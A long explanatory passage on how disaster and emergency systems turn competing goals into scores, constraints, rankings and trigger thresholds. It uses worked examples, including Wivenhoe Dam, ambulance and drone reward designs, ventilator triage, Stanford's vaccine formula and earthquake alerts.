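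Software that ranks deployments by a weighted sum will never pick some sensible compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose one deployment protects all of a town and none of a forest, another protects all of the forest and none of the town, and a third protects 40% of each. If the two weights add up to 1, the larger is at least a half, so one of the extreme deployments always scores 50 points or more. The compromise always scores 40, so the software never picks it.

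### The price of a statistical life

Economists usually avoid arbitrary weights by measuring each goal in money, including deaths. The standard measure for deaths is the value of a statistical life. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* defines it as the amount people would together be willing to pay for safety improvements that reduce the expected number of deaths by one. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $125 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would pay $12.5 million in total, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The agency acknowledges that the term has often caused misunderstanding. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would sell their life.

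The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the value of a statistical life when it decides which projects to fund to protect against future disasters. A project qualifies as cost-effective if its benefits at least equal its costs. FEMA's *BCA Toolkit Release Notes* (2020) put this value at about $7.5 million. The agency changed its method in 2021, and FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) raised the value from $11.6 million to $12.5 million. Much of the increase since 2020 therefore came from the new method rather than from a change in Americans' attitudes to the risk of dying.

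FEMA's *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis* now lists a newer version of that report. FEMA's current value of a statistical life probably follows the Department of Transportation's, since the two agencies' values matched in 2020 ($11.6 million) and 2022 ($12.5 million). *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024) also confirms that FEMA's parent department uses the Transportation figure when it analyses regulations. That figure is $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025, so FEMA's current value is likely to be in that range.

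The clearest recent change was to the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* explains that the White House budget office raised the rate from 3.1% back to 7% on April 8, 2025. According to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' notice *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*, the higher rate applies to every project that FEMA had not awarded by that date. A 2026 webinar from the consultancy Tidal Basin, *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA) Updates*, still gave the rate as 7%.

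The discount rate can matter more than the value assigned to a life. For example, a tornado shelter might cost $5 million, last 50 years and prevent an average of 0.02 deaths a year, or one death over its lifetime. At $12.5 million per death, its benefits have a present value of $6.3 million at the old rate and $3.5 million at the new one. The shelter would therefore no longer qualify, because its benefits are now worth less than it costs.

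Money values have the advantage that anyone can inspect and dispute them. FEMA's 2023 figures imply that a death counts as much as 310,000 hours of lost time, or a day without electricity for 63,000 people. Working out the corresponding rates in the wildfire score takes some arithmetic with the regional maxima. A common scale also makes it harder for an agency to spend $50 million per life saved on one project while rejecting another that would save lives for $1 million each.

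There are serious objections to valuing lives by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. What people will pay depends on what they have, so a survey of poor people gives a lower value than a survey of rich people. Using one national average avoids rating residents by income, but it leaves open whether every death should count the same. People might also refuse any sum to accept certain death, and a system that decides whether to open a floodgate above a particular village faces a choice much closer to that than to a small risk.

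The calculation may also leave out some deaths. FEMA's guidance lets applicants count avoided deaths and injuries only for certain kinds of projects, including tornado shelters, earthquake retrofits and wildfire work. These are mainly cases where people have little warning or cannot leave. For any other project, the calculation assigns no value to saved lives, even if everyone involved expects the project to save some.

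### The cost of going without

Market prices are a particularly bad guide to the value of relief supplies, because the people who need them most may have no money. Jin (2025), in *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning*, nevertheless uses them to train software that opens and closes relief warehouses. In simplified form, the reward in each period is:

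reward = log((1 + V × kits delivered) / (1 + cost))

V is the market value of a kit, and the cost includes transport and penalties for poor planning. Because the reward depends on a ratio, delivering 1,000 kits for $20,000 earns almost the same reward as delivering 500 for $10,000. If the software can deliver the 500 for $9,000, its reward is higher when it leaves the other 500 people without supplies. The reward is also no higher for reaching a place that has waited for days.

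José Holguín-Veras and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2013, in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*. They argued that relief planners should minimise the sum of logistics costs and deprivation costs. A deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering that people experience because they lack a good or service, and it rises faster and faster as the wait grows. A curve for drinking water that researchers in this field have often used is:

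g(t) = exp(1.5031 + 0.1172t) − exp(1.5031)

Here t is the number of hours a person has gone without water, and g is the cost in dollars. The cost is about $70 after one day, $1,240 after two and $20,800 after three, doubling roughly every six hours. After five days it reaches $5.8 million. The US Department of Transportation adopted the same figure as its value of a statistical life in 2008, which suggests that the researchers fitted the curve to reach that value when a person would die of thirst.

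In a 2016 follow-up, Holguín-Veras and colleagues estimated such curves using contingent valuation, surveying people on how much they would pay for water after going without it for a given time. But FEMA's standard value for lost drinking water is a flat $138 per person per day, so ten days without water for one person counts the same as one day for ten people.

The shape of the curve can change a delivery plan. Suppose two villages have 100 residents each, and a relief agency has one truck that can supply one village a day. A trip to the near village costs $200 and a trip to the far one costs $1,000. If the agency must make one delivery a day at the lowest transport cost, the truck goes to the near village every day. Over four days this costs $800, and the far village gets nothing for 96 hours. Alternating between the villages over the same four days costs $2,400.

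On the curve above, if each delivery resets the clock to zero, the cheaper plan causes about $34.6 million of deprivation costs and the alternating plan about $0.4 million. That difference far outweighs the $1,600 the cheaper plan saves on transport. The alternating plan is better only because deprivation costs accelerate as a wait gets longer. If suffering grew in proportion to time, the two plans would have the same deprivation cost, because the waits in each village add up to 96 hours per person either way. Transport cost would then decide between them, and the truck would go back to the near village every day.

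That also makes the result sensitive to the curve's growth rate. If the rate is 10% higher, the cost of a 96-hour wait about triples. Such curves are based on surveys of people imagining thirst, and poorer respondents may offer less money because they have less. Resetting the clock when a truck arrives is also questionable, because a severely dehydrated child doesn't recover immediately.

A more basic objection is that adding up suffering allows many small hardships to outweigh a death. On this curve, 82,000 people who each go without water for a day count as much as one person who dies of thirst. Some people will find that reasonable, while others will say that no number of people going thirsty for a day is as bad as a death. Refusing to put a price on suffering doesn't avoid this judgement, because a plan that minimises transport cost alone values suffering at zero.

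### Large penalties and fixed limits

Someone who rejects such trades can't always prevent them with a very large penalty, and Tarnside's ambulance score shows why. Leaving aside the exemption for distant addresses, posting the spare crew in the town adds 9 points a week, and posting it in the valley adds 1.8 (6 points for six urgent calls, minus 4.2 for driving). If an engineer subtracts 20 points whenever the valley has no crew, the town post scores −11, so the crew goes to the valley.

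Then the town holds a festival, and a crew there would reach 30 more urgent calls in time. The town post scores 30 − 20 = 10 points, so the software leaves the valley uncovered in the town's busiest week. The engineer could raise the penalty to 1,000 points, which no festival at Tarnside would outweigh. But suppose that in an ordinary week the service can keep its crew in the town and rely on a neighbouring service to cover the valley, and that this arrangement fails in 0.5% of weeks. The average penalty is then only 5 points, so the town post scores 4 and beats the valley post again, as it would at any failure rate below 0.72%.

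A constraint prevents this exchange. If the board permits at most a 0.1% chance of leaving the valley without a crew, the software has to reject the arrangement with the neighbour, however many points it would gain. This protects people whose safety would repeatedly be traded for small gains elsewhere under a weighted sum, and it lets the board make a promise that residents can understand.

*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rescue system that uses both a weighted sum and a constraint. A high-altitude platform scans the disaster area and estimates how much help each region needs from drones, using a weighted sum of victim density, disaster intensity, difficult conditions, poor communications and poor access. But the platform can't commit the drones to a plan until its average confidence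 in the data for each region is at least 0.90.

The limit prevents the platform from sending drones to the wrong place because of a bad early scan. However, the drones must wait at a confidence of 0.89 even if the scan shows a crowded building on fire, and the rule gives no credit for confidence above 0.90. The weighted sum can have the opposite problem, because with equal weights it can give a nearly empty region a higher estimated need than a crowded one if the emptier region has debris, no phone signal and blocked roads. That may be right for estimating how capable the drones must be, but it would be a poor way to decide whom to rescue first.

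Constraints contain hidden exchange rates between goals. Analysts can recover them by calculating how much the score would rise if the limit were slightly looser, which economists call the shadow price. At Tarnside, requiring a crew in the valley lowers the score by 7.2 points a week, which is worth as much as seven urgent calls in the town. The board may find the requirement worth that loss, but it should probably know the number before it votes.

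### Goals in strict order

Ranked objectives go further than a single limit. The system compares plans on the most important goal first and considers the second only if the plans tie on the first. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. It suits people who think no amount of property can compensate for a death, and it requires only a ranking, which a committee can agree on more easily than a set of weights.

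A strict order that puts deaths first is often useless if taken literally. Two plans will almost never have exactly the same expected number of deaths, so the lower goals will almost never affect the choice. A plan with 0.500 expected deaths beats one with 0.501, even if it destroys 10,000 more homes. The order is also hard to use in systems that learn from a single reward, because no single numerical score can reproduce a strict order over two goals that vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. For a fixed list of plans, a large enough weight on deaths can reproduce the order, but the same weight may fail when new plans are added or probabilities are small.

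The usual solution is to define when a goal is met. For instance, the first goal might count as met whenever fewer than 0.01 deaths are expected, and the system may then work on the second. This makes the ranking usable, but whoever sets the threshold also decides how much risk to life to accept for the sake of the lower goals.

### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River in Queensland, stores drinking water and keeps space above its normal full level to catch floods. People ran it by a written manual, using computer models to estimate inflows and river levels, and no automated system chose the releases. The manual nevertheless contained a ranked objective of the kind that a program could follow. In descending order, the engineers had to:

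1. keep the dam structurally safe;
2. give urban areas the best possible protection from flooding;
3. minimise disruption to rural life downstream;
4. finish the flood with the reservoir at its normal full level;
5. limit harm to riverside plants and animals.

The manual linked this order to the predicted lake level. Below 68.5 metres, the engineers concentrated on limiting disruption to rural life, mainly by keeping low bridges open, and could release up to 1,900 cubic metres a second. Between 68.5 and 74 metres, they concentrated on protecting urban areas and could release up to 4,000 cubic metres a second. Above 74 metres, the safety of the dam came first and there was no release limit. Rural life, the third goal, could determine releases at low levels because the manual treated the first two goals as met.

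Heavy rain began to fill the lake on January 6, and the level passed 68.5 metres on the morning of January 8. The engineers kept trying to keep bridges open. Much heavier rain followed, and on January 11 they switched to protecting the dam. Releases reached about 7,500 cubic metres a second that evening, and the river flooded thousands of homes and businesses in Brisbane and Ipswich. At this stage the engineers applied the top of the ranking as written, and it's hard to fault that priority, since a dam collapse would have been far worse than the flood.

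The dispute was mostly about the earlier days, when the lake still had space. Releasing water at 4,000 cubic metres a second instead of 1,900 for one day frees as much as 181 million cubic metres, or about an eighth of the dam's flood space. Nobody thought that a few bridges mattered more than Brisbane, but water held back to keep them open took up space that the engineers might later need to protect the city.

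Suppose, with made-up numbers, that closing the bridges for an early release costs $2 million, that the forecast gives a 5% chance of a flood causing $2 billion of urban damage, and that the early release would reduce that damage by a tenth. The release would prevent $10 million of damage on average, so an objective measured in money would close the bridges. A ranking that counted any chance of urban flooding would close them before almost every storm. A ranking that counted only rain already on the ground would keep them open until the lake rose. All three could be described as putting the city above the bridges, and they differ only in how they treat an uncertain flood.

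The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry, led by Justice Catherine Holmes, reported in March 2012 that the engineers had breached the manual by failing to use the required strategy from the morning of January 8 until the evening of January 9. It also found that the engineers' report on the flood was misleading, because they had matched their decisions to the manual's strategies afterwards. It referred three engineers to the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission, which found no official misconduct. It is much less clear how much damage the breach caused. Mark Babister, a hydrologist who advised the inquiry, concluded that the operators had come close to the best possible result within the limits of the manual and the available forecasts.

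Thousands of flood victims then sued Seqwater, which operated the dam, along with another state-owned water company, SunWater, and the State of Queensland. In November 2019 the New South Wales Supreme Court found all three liable for negligence, holding that the engineers should have taken more account of forecast rain and released more water earlier. Queensland and SunWater settled for A$440 million in 2021. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding against it because the claimants had not proved its engineers negligent. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2022, so Seqwater paid the victims nothing.

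## Whose survival counts when there is not enough for everyone?

A total of expected deaths doesn't show who dies, whether designers weight it, price it or rank it above everything else. Similarly, an average wait doesn't show who waits longest. Suppose an ambulance service covers two districts. District A has 100 urgent calls a week, and its patients wait six minutes. District B has 20, and its patients wait 14. The service then moves a crew towards A, which cuts the wait there to five minutes and lengthens it in B to 17. The average falls from 7.3 minutes to 7.0, so the move is an improvement under an objective based on the average, although every patient in B waits three minutes longer.

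### From the average to the worst-off

A family of formulas called power means runs from the plain average to the position of the worst-off person. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use it to train systems whose decisions affect several groups at once:

W = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + u_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p)

N is the number of people or groups, u is the benefit each one gets, and p is a number no higher than 1. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, small benefits count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply all N benefits and take the Nth root), which economists call Nash welfare. At minus infinity only the smallest benefit counts.

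The inputs have to be benefits, because with waiting times the lowest numbers belong to the luckiest patients. One way to convert the waits in A and B is to count the minutes saved compared with a wait of half an hour. Another is to use the Ontario survival curve and treat every call as a cardiac arrest. With each patient counted once, the move gives these results:

| p | Name | Minutes saved, before and after | Chance of survival, before and after |
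|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 22.67, 23.00 | 8.2%, 10.1% |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 22.43, 22.42 | 6.8%, 7.3% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 22.15, 21.67 | 4.6%, 2.8% |
| −∞ | Worst-off | 16, 13 | 1.3%, 0.6% |

If the service measures benefit in minutes, the move is an improvement only when p is above about 0.03. If it measures benefit in survival, the move is an improvement whenever p is above about −0.16, because the sixth minute matters so much to a cardiac arrest patient in A. The unit of benefit can therefore decide the result as easily as p can, and so can the choice between counting patients and counting districts. If the service counts each district once, the move lowers the plain average of minutes saved from 20 to 19, so it is not an improvement even at p = 1.

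No value of p is obviously right, and a committee probably won't agree on one. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a small portfolio of policies so that, for every p, at least one achieves a set fraction of the best possible score, say 90%. Their algorithm first trains the best policy for a p low enough to closely approximate the worst-off rule (about −24 for 12 groups). It then finds a higher p up to which that policy still meets the 90% guarantee, trains a new policy there, and repeats until p reaches 1. It doesn't have to check every value in between, because a power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the bottom of an interval is at least 90% of the best score at the top, the policy meets the guarantee throughout the interval.

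In Kim and colleagues' synthetic disaster example, an aid agency shares limited supplies among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, density and distance from infrastructure. When a cluster gets less than it needs, there is a 30% chance that its need grows. They generated 10,000 candidate policies from priorities an official might plausibly hold, such as the lowest income, the largest population or the greatest unmet need per person. With one policy, their method achieved at least 71% of the best score at every p. With two it achieved 90%, and with four, 99.8%. Four policies picked at random achieved only 61%.

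Officials can compare four plans far more easily than 10,000, but by then the designers have already chosen how to weigh residents' needs. The formula gives every cluster equal weight, although clusters range from 36 to 2,782 residents, so one resident of the smallest counts as much as 77 residents of the largest. Each cluster's reward is the average of the share of its initial need that the agency meets and its share of all the aid. Fifty units of aid cover the whole need of the smallest cluster, which is high-income, but only 5% of the need of a low-income cluster with 1,405 residents. The same delivery therefore raises the need term 20 times as much in the high-income cluster. The article's main text describes this term as the fraction of *unmet* need, while the appendix uses the fraction met. Kim and colleagues surely intended the appendix's version, since the other would reward the agency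 for leaving needs unmet.

### Four positions

*Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (Shehadeh and Snyder, 2021) reports that researchers have no generally accepted definition of equity. Most proposals for emergencies take one of four positions or a mixture of them.

The simplest rule is to save the most lives, counting each person once. If every call in A and B were a cardiac arrest, moving the crew would raise expected survivors from 9.8 a week to 12.2, even though the number in B would fall from 0.26 to 0.12. Supporters of this rule can point out that any other choice lets somebody die whom the service could have saved. Critics usually object that the same people lose every week. A resident of B who accepts losing once by chance may reasonably object to a rule that puts B last each time.

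Counting life-years gives more weight to people who would live longer if they survived. Suppose one ventilator could give a 75-year-old an 80% chance of ten more years, or a 30-year-old a 50% chance of 50 more. Saving the most lives favours the older patient. The expected life-years are 8 for the older patient and 25 for the younger, so counting life-years favours the younger one. Many people find that intuitive, because the younger patient has had less life so far. But the rule also gives lower priority to disabled people whom doctors expect to die sooner, and it penalises poor people because poverty has shortened their life expectancy.

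Others give priority to whoever is worst off, an idea that operations researchers usually trace to the philosopher John Rawls. In facility planning it becomes the p-centre problem, which places a fixed number of stations to minimise the longest distance between any demand point and its nearest station. A single remote farm can then determine the plan. A milder version gives the worst off extra weight but still counts everyone else. Both versions require someone to define "worst off", since the patient with the longest wait may be neither the sickest nor the poorest.

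Equal access aims to give everyone a similar wait or a similar distance to help. If that is the only aim, a service can meet it by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The gap between A and B was eight minutes before the move and 12 after it, but the service could close the gap by making patients in A wait 14 minutes as well. Inequality measures such as the range and the Gini coefficient share this defect because, as Shehadeh and Snyder note, they measure how unequal a distribution is but not how good it is. Swapping the outcomes of two villages also leaves these measures unchanged, even if one village has had the worse outcome for decades.

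### Does equal access value some lives more than others?

The economists Stefan Felder and Henrik Brinkmann argued in 2002 that equal access to emergency care implies valuing lives differently in different places, because saving a life costs more where few people live. Suppose an extra ambulance crew costs $1 million a year anywhere. It would shorten 5,000 urgent responses by one minute in a city, or 100 responses by four minutes in a remote district. If every minute saves one patient in 500, the city crew saves ten lives a year at $100,000 each, and the remote crew saves 0.8 at $1.25 million each. A service that sends the crew to the remote district to make waits more equal gives up 12.5 city lives for each remote life it saves. That ratio is an implied weight, a value that a system's choices place on a person or a goal whether or not anyone wrote it down.

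Defenders of equal access can reply that everyone has the same claim on help, but some claims take more resources to meet because of where people live. Meeting those claims doesn't mean valuing rural residents more, just as a post office that charges the same postage to every destination doesn't value rural letters more than urban ones. The comparison is limited because the ten people in the city also have claims, which go unmet.

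A better reply is that maximising survivors also treats people unequally. It spends money so that the last dollar saves as many lives in one place as in another, even if people's chances of rescue then differ. Equal access gives everyone the same wait, but saving a life then costs more in some places than in others. No plan can equalise both where population density varies. We can conclude from the cost argument that equal access saves fewer lives for the same money, but not which of the two ought to be equal.

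Asking which rule people would choose if they didn't know where they would live doesn't settle the question either. If they had an equal chance of being any of the callers, the rule that saves the most lives would give them the best odds of survival. Rawls thought that people choosing without such knowledge would instead try to make the worst position as good as possible, but he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about where to post ambulances.

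The conflict is also smaller in practice than in the example. Each additional crew in the city saves fewer people than the last, so at some point a dollar saves more lives in the remote district. Many services set a minimum standard for everyone and use what remains to save as many people as possible. The shadow price of that minimum shows how many more people could be saved elsewhere if it were lowered slightly.

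### A reward that is the same for every village

Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, presents a dispatch system for Rivers State, Nigeria, where emergency facilities cluster around the city of Port Harcourt and the rural north has few. The system learns by trial and error to choose a facility for each incident. Tonwe describes its reward as equity-aware, in contrast to systems that aim to be fast on average. The reward is:

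reward = 1 − α(t − t*)

Here t is the travel time from the chosen facility, t* is the travel time from the fastest suitable facility, and α sets the penalty for each minute of difference. If the system picks the fastest suitable facility, it earns the full reward of 1, whether the incident is in a city four minutes from help or a remote village 60 minutes from help. If the village had a clinic 15 minutes away and the government closed it, t* would rise from 15 minutes to 60, and the reward would still be 1.

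The formula is equivalent to the objective that Tonwe wants to replace. The map fixes t* for any incident, so the total penalty over many incidents is α times the total travel time, minus a constant, and the same choices minimise both. The simulation also gives every facility unlimited capacity, so help for one caller never delays help for another, and the system has no scarce resource to distribute between places.

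The test results are weak evidence about fairness for the same reason. OPTIC-ER chose the fastest facility every time, while a rule that sent the nearest one by straight-line distance chose the fastest in 63% of cases and was 17 minutes slower on average. But the system's inputs include how much slower each facility is than the best one, so it only had to pick the facility with a value of zero. Looking up the shortest time in the same table would give identical dispatches without any learning. Of the 500 new incidents in the test, only 197 had a suitable facility that the simulated roads could reach, and the best possible time for those averaged 31 minutes. The perfect score excludes the other 303, some of which may reflect gaps in the road map.

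Tonwe's planning tools do more for equity than the dispatch reward does. They map the areas that no facility can reach quickly and propose sites for new facilities. In Ahoada West, Tonwe estimates that five more fire stations would cut the average response time from 60 minutes to nine. Planners could make the dispatch reward reflect such differences by scoring travel time directly and giving long waits extra weight.

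### Triage, fairness and order in a drone fleet

Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, put several ideas of fairness into one reward. Five simulated drones carry supplies to as many as 50 patients, whom the system classes as Stable, Urgent or Critical, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Each patient has a countdown of 220 time steps. The main terms that concern patients are these:

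| Term | Size | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 × weight × remaining steps / 300 | Speed, above all for Critical patients |
| Fixed bonus | 12 per delivery | Serving anyone, whatever their class |
| Progress | 2, 4 or 6 per delivery, by class, up to a target | Completing more of the urgent work |
| Waiting | −0.015 per waiting patient per step | Clearing the queue, whatever the class |
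| Death | −30, −37.5 or −45, by initial class | Preventing deaths, with a moderate preference for Critical patients |
| Fairness | 50 × a fairness score | Similar service rates for the three classes |
| Ordering | 50 × the share of pairs in the right order | Reaching Critical patients before Stable ones |
| Response gap | Scale of 100 | Shorter waits for Critical patients than for Stable ones |

The weights of 3 and 1 overstate the preference for Critical patients. With the fixed bonus and progress term included, an immediate delivery earns about 40 points for a Critical patient and 21 for a Stable one, a ratio of less than two to one. The ratio of penalties for deaths is 1.5 to one. The reward also weighs some flying errors oddly against deaths. It deducts 300 points for trying to land in the wrong place, as much as for the deaths of ten Stable patients. This penalty presumably helps to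 train the drones, but the formula does not limit it to training situations where no patient is at stake.

Patients' weights rise as their condition worsens, which protects people in the less severe classes from waiting indefinitely but can also make a late delivery earn more than an early one. Reaching a Stable patient after 20 steps earns 6.7 points from the delivery term, while reaching the same patient at step 100 earns 12 if they have become Critical by then. Other terms discourage delay, but Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't always fall as a patient waits. Their results show no obvious sign of drones delaying deliveries. Over 100 test runs, Critical patients waited 70 steps on average, Urgent patients 79 and Stable patients 93, and in late training the drones reached between 92% and 98% of each class.

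The contribution of the fairness and ordering terms is less clear. Calyam and colleagues compared their system with four other learning methods, but trained them all on the same reward. They also removed information from the drones' inputs, and the number of patients served fell from 48 to 32 without the triage weights. Neither experiment removed a term from the reward, so the good results might have come from the delivery and death terms alone.

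The fairness term compares triage classes but not places. Other terms penalise drones for choosing patients whose shortest route runs mostly through high wind or poor signal. After a disaster, the areas with these conditions may well be the worst-hit neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods contained a typical mix of Stable, Urgent and Critical patients, the drones could neglect everyone there and still get a nearly perfect fairness score.

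In a more realistic flight simulator, the trained system reached 70% of patients, and a rule that sent drones to the nearest patient reached 64%. A strict-priority rule, which took patients in order of triage class and then by remaining time, reached only 17%. Critical patients make up about a third of arrivals, so even if all of that rule's deliveries had gone to them, about half of them would have received nothing. The rule probably failed the people it was meant to favour because always flying to the most urgent patient wasted too much time and battery.

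### Ventilators and the organ-failure score

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American crisis plans proposed rationing ventilators with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives up to four points for each of six organ systems, and a higher total predicts a higher risk of death. The plans generally put patients with low scores first to save the most lives.

That reasoning requires a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked this in 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with equal scores. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk, and the crisis plans would have given them lower priority. A Black patient can then lose a ventilator to a White patient who is no more likely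 to survive, so the rule fails to serve its purpose of saving the most lives. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a larger study, of 166,751 patients, in which SOFA and two similar scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

Evidence from COVID-19 patients points the same way, with less certainty. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and found that Black patients had greater odds of a score of six or more. That result alone could mean that the Black patients were sicker. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients in another hospital system, but no significant difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care. Higher scores without more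 deaths are what one would expect if the score overstates Black patients' risk. All of these studies used patients' records to estimate what a rationing rule would do, and did not count patients who actually lost a ventilator.

State health departments and hospital committees chose these rules, mostly on the advice of doctors and ethicists. Some states had consulted the public before the pandemic, but many of the people at risk could influence the plans only by complaining, as disability groups did in several states. In April 2020, the federal health department's civil rights office announced that Alabama had withdrawn criteria that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities.

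### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine received its first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* promised frontline workers urgent access and set out a plan to vaccinate about 35,000 people in two to three months. But only seven of the first 5,000 doses went to residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) quotes their representatives as saying that more than 1,300 others had no plan for vaccination. A lottery among all 35,000 workers would have given residents and fellows roughly 185 doses.

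Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients got doses instead of residents. The cause was a simple points formula, which MIT Technology Review published a few days later. It gave points for age and for the infection rate among staff in the same job and department, but it didn't measure contact with COVID-19 patients. Residents are mostly young, and they rotate between departments. Although a Stanford manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire, 2020), this was more likely a specification failure. The formula added up the points as written, but the points left out the exposure that the hospital had promised to put first.

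Stanford's leaders chose the formula, and the residents learned the result just before vaccinations began. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents complained that senior staff who had worked from home since March were ahead of them. Residents then protested outside the hospital, and Stanford apologised. Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The residents had considerable influence on the new method, though they apparently had no say in the original. But the hospital could not easily do without these doctors, and cleaners or porters with the same complaint might have waited longer for an answer.

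### Hospital relief in proportion to revenue

The third rule shared out money. Congress gave American health care providers $178 billion to respond to COVID-19 and to replace lost income, and *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* notes that the law left the allocation largely to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department distributed the first $50 billion by giving each provider about 2% of its past annual revenue from patients. A hospital that took in $1 billion a year could expect about $20 million, and one that took in $200 million could expect about $4 million, regardless of how many COVID-19 patients either had.

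Revenue was a reasonable proxy for lost income, and officials had the data to pay quickly. But it was a poor proxy for medical need, because private insurers pay much more than public programmes for the same care. The health policy organisation KFF calculated in May 2020 that the hospitals with the largest share of private revenue received about $44,000 per bed, and those with the smallest share about $21,000. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) covers the years just before the pandemic. Its finding implies that a formula based on revenue would give hospitals with many Black patients less for the same amount of care. Pragya Kakani and colleagues found in 2020 that, among counties that received similar relief, those with large Black populations had more COVID-19 and greater health needs.

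A separate programme paid hospitals with many COVID-19 cases. Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US*, studied its payments to 952 hospitals and hospital groups. Those with more cases received more money, as intended, but so did academic hospitals that had been richer before the pandemic. Small rural hospitals with critical-access status received less. Federal officials chose both formulas under great time pressure. Hospitals could lobby them, and the department later set aside money for hospitals that serve many poor patients. Patients had no formal part in the choice, and most would have had no way of knowing that their hospital's past income had determined its share.

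## When should a warning, barrier or payout trigger itself?

The federal officials who divided hospital relief by revenue had a few weeks to choose a formula and could correct it with later payments. Some systems have to act within seconds, or have to act hours before anyone knows how bad an event will be. Their owners therefore choose in advance a trigger threshold, the forecast or measured value at which the system acts by itself.

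### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the event comes, and that it prevents a loss L if the event does come. If the probability of the event is p, acting costs C and waiting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C < pL, or

p > C / L

For example, hauling a village's fishing boats ashore might cost 1 unit, and a storm might destroy boats worth 20. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. If the village hauls its boats on 100 days when the chance of a storm is exactly 5%, it spends 100 units and saves boats worth 20 units five times, so it breaks even. It also raises 95 false alarms, so anyone who judged the system by how often it was right would call it useless.

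The same arithmetic can be run backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. A needless haul wastes 1 unit, and a missed storm loses 19 units more than hauling would have, so a 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad. The ratio is 99 at a threshold of 1% and 1 at 50%. An official who chooses 50% because it means "more likely than not" therefore treats a missed flood and a needless evacuation as equally harmful. Every trigger threshold implies such a ratio, whether or not the people who set it worked it out. If L includes deaths, working out the ratio also requires an exchange rate between deaths and the cost of acting, such as the value of a statistical life.

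The threshold rises if action would prevent only a share e of the loss. Acting is then worthwhile when p > C/(eL). If hauling saves half the boats, the threshold doubles to 10%. If it saves fewer than one boat in 20, hauling costs more than the loss it prevents, even when the storm is certain.

False alarms may also make people less likely to respond next time. Let F be the future harm that one false alarm causes in this way. Acting now costs C + (1 − p)F on average, so it is worth doing when

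p > (C + F) / (L + F)

If each false alarm leads 1% of the boat owners to ignore all later warnings, and five real storms lie ahead, then F is about 5 × 1% × 20, or 1 unit, and the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. Misses can destroy trust too, which lowers the threshold. Few warning services have measured either effect well enough to include it in the formula.

The rule also assumes a single decision, but a system can often wait for better data. Waiting makes p more accurate but leaves less time to act, which reduces e, and this trade-off is the main difficulty in earthquake warning.

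### How an earthquake alert chooses its phones

An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave (the P-wave) and a slower, more damaging one (the S-wave). Sensors near the epicentre detect the P-wave, and an alert can then reach people before the S-wave does. S-waves travel at 3 to 3.5 kilometres a second, according to the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi, interviewed in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026). Strong shaking therefore reaches someone 100 kilometres from the epicentre about 30 seconds after the earthquake starts, and someone 50 kilometres away after about 15. An alert sent eight seconds after the start gives them 22 and seven seconds of warning. An alert sent after 24 seconds gives the first person six seconds and the second none.

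Mousavi explains that an earthquake's magnitude is hard to estimate until the fault has finished breaking. An early alert therefore relies on a guess about the earthquake's final size. A system that requires strong evidence will raise few false alarms but will warn the people in most danger too late.

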